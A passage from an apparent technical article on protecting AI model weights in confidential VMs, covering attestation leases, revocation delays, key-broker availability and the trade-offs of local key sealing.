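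An owner who wants more control can build a lease into the measured guest. The guest then requests permission again at a fixed interval with a new nonce and new evidence. If the broker refuses, the guest stops the application and erases both the key and the weights. Suppose NVIDIA revokes a firmware version because of a serious flaw. The longest time before a guest with that firmware stops is

$$t_{\max} = T + A$$

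where $T$ is the interval between requests and $A$ is the maximum age of the verifier's revocation data. With hourly requests and data that the verifier refreshes once a day, the guest could run for another 25 hours. Cutting $T$ to five minutes would still leave just over 24, so the owner should shorten $A$ first.

A lease works only while the guest is uncompromised. An attacker who has broken into the VM and copied $K$ can still use it to decrypt the ciphertext $C$ after the lease expires. The owner can encrypt the next version of the model with a new key and retire the old one, but anyone who kept $K$ and $C$ still has the old version.

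The owner can check the guest again at each restart, as long as the guest doesn't save the key on disk. *C8s* keeps decryption keys only in the pod's encrypted memory, never in Kubernetes' own store for secrets. At the Linux conference All Systems Go! (2026), Matias Vara Larsen of Red Hat presented a similar approach for a VM's system disk. The VM encrypts the disk with a random key at first boot, stores the key in a broker, and has to attest again at every later boot to get it back.

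If a GPU resets while its VM keeps running, the guest should delete $K$ and its old GPU verdict. It then has to ask the broker for $K$ again, so that the GPU is checked against the owner's current policy as well as the policy inside the guest.

A planned update to the driver, guest image or GPU firmware changes the evidence, so NVIDIA requires updated reference values before the broker releases production keys again. NVIDIA also tells operators to keep the old values in case they need to roll back, but the owner should remove them from the active policy. Otherwise, a hostile host could start an old guest image with known flaws and receive the key.

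Google Cloud labels each Confidential Space image "LATEST" for about a month and "STABLE" for about six, and it can remove "STABLE" early if someone finds a critical vulnerability. A policy that requires "STABLE" then rejects the image without any action by the owner. Google advises against requiring "LATEST" for long-running workloads, because the release of a new image mid-run could make the workload fail at its next token refresh.

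### When the broker or verifier is down

The same strictness makes the model depend on several services. NVIDIA's acceptance tests require the workload to fail closed when Trustee or the key store is down, or when verification data has expired. Suppose the broker, the GPU verifier and NVIDIA's manifest service are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. A release needs all three:

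$$0.999^3 \approx 0.997$$

That leaves about 26 hours a year in which no VM can get a key. Running VMs are affected only if they have a lease to renew. The worst case is a power failure that restarts a whole data centre during one of those hours, because every server then needs a key at once.

Running several brokers reduces the risk. NVIDIA's general release doesn't include high availability or an external key store for Trustee, so the operator has to arrange both. The brokers must share their lists of used nonces and disabled keys. Otherwise, if an owner disables a key on one broker during an emergency, another may still release it.

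The owner can also let a guest continue for a grace period, $G$, when a lease renewal gets no answer. A guest that receives an explicit refusal still stops at once, but the host controls the network and can block the refusal, making it look like an outage. The longest exposure becomes $T + A + G$, so the owner has to choose $G$ as if a hostile host will use all of it.

Local sealing lets a guest restart without contacting the broker. Sealing generally means encrypting a secret so that only the same machine, running the same measured software, can recover it. After the broker first releases $K$, the guest stores a sealed copy for later restarts, which then work even when the broker is down. Azure has a preview of local sealing.

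The drawback of sealing is that the owner no longer takes part in the decision to release $K$. Disabling $K$ at the broker has no effect on a sealed copy. A seal based on the VM's boot measurements also doesn't cover the GPU, so it would still open if the host replaced the GPU during the restart. The measured guest would have to attest the new GPU itself before unsealing $K$, possibly with old revocation data. These risks may be acceptable for keeping a public-facing service online if its model is only modestly valuable, but an owner whose weights are worth far more than a day's revenue should accept the outage.
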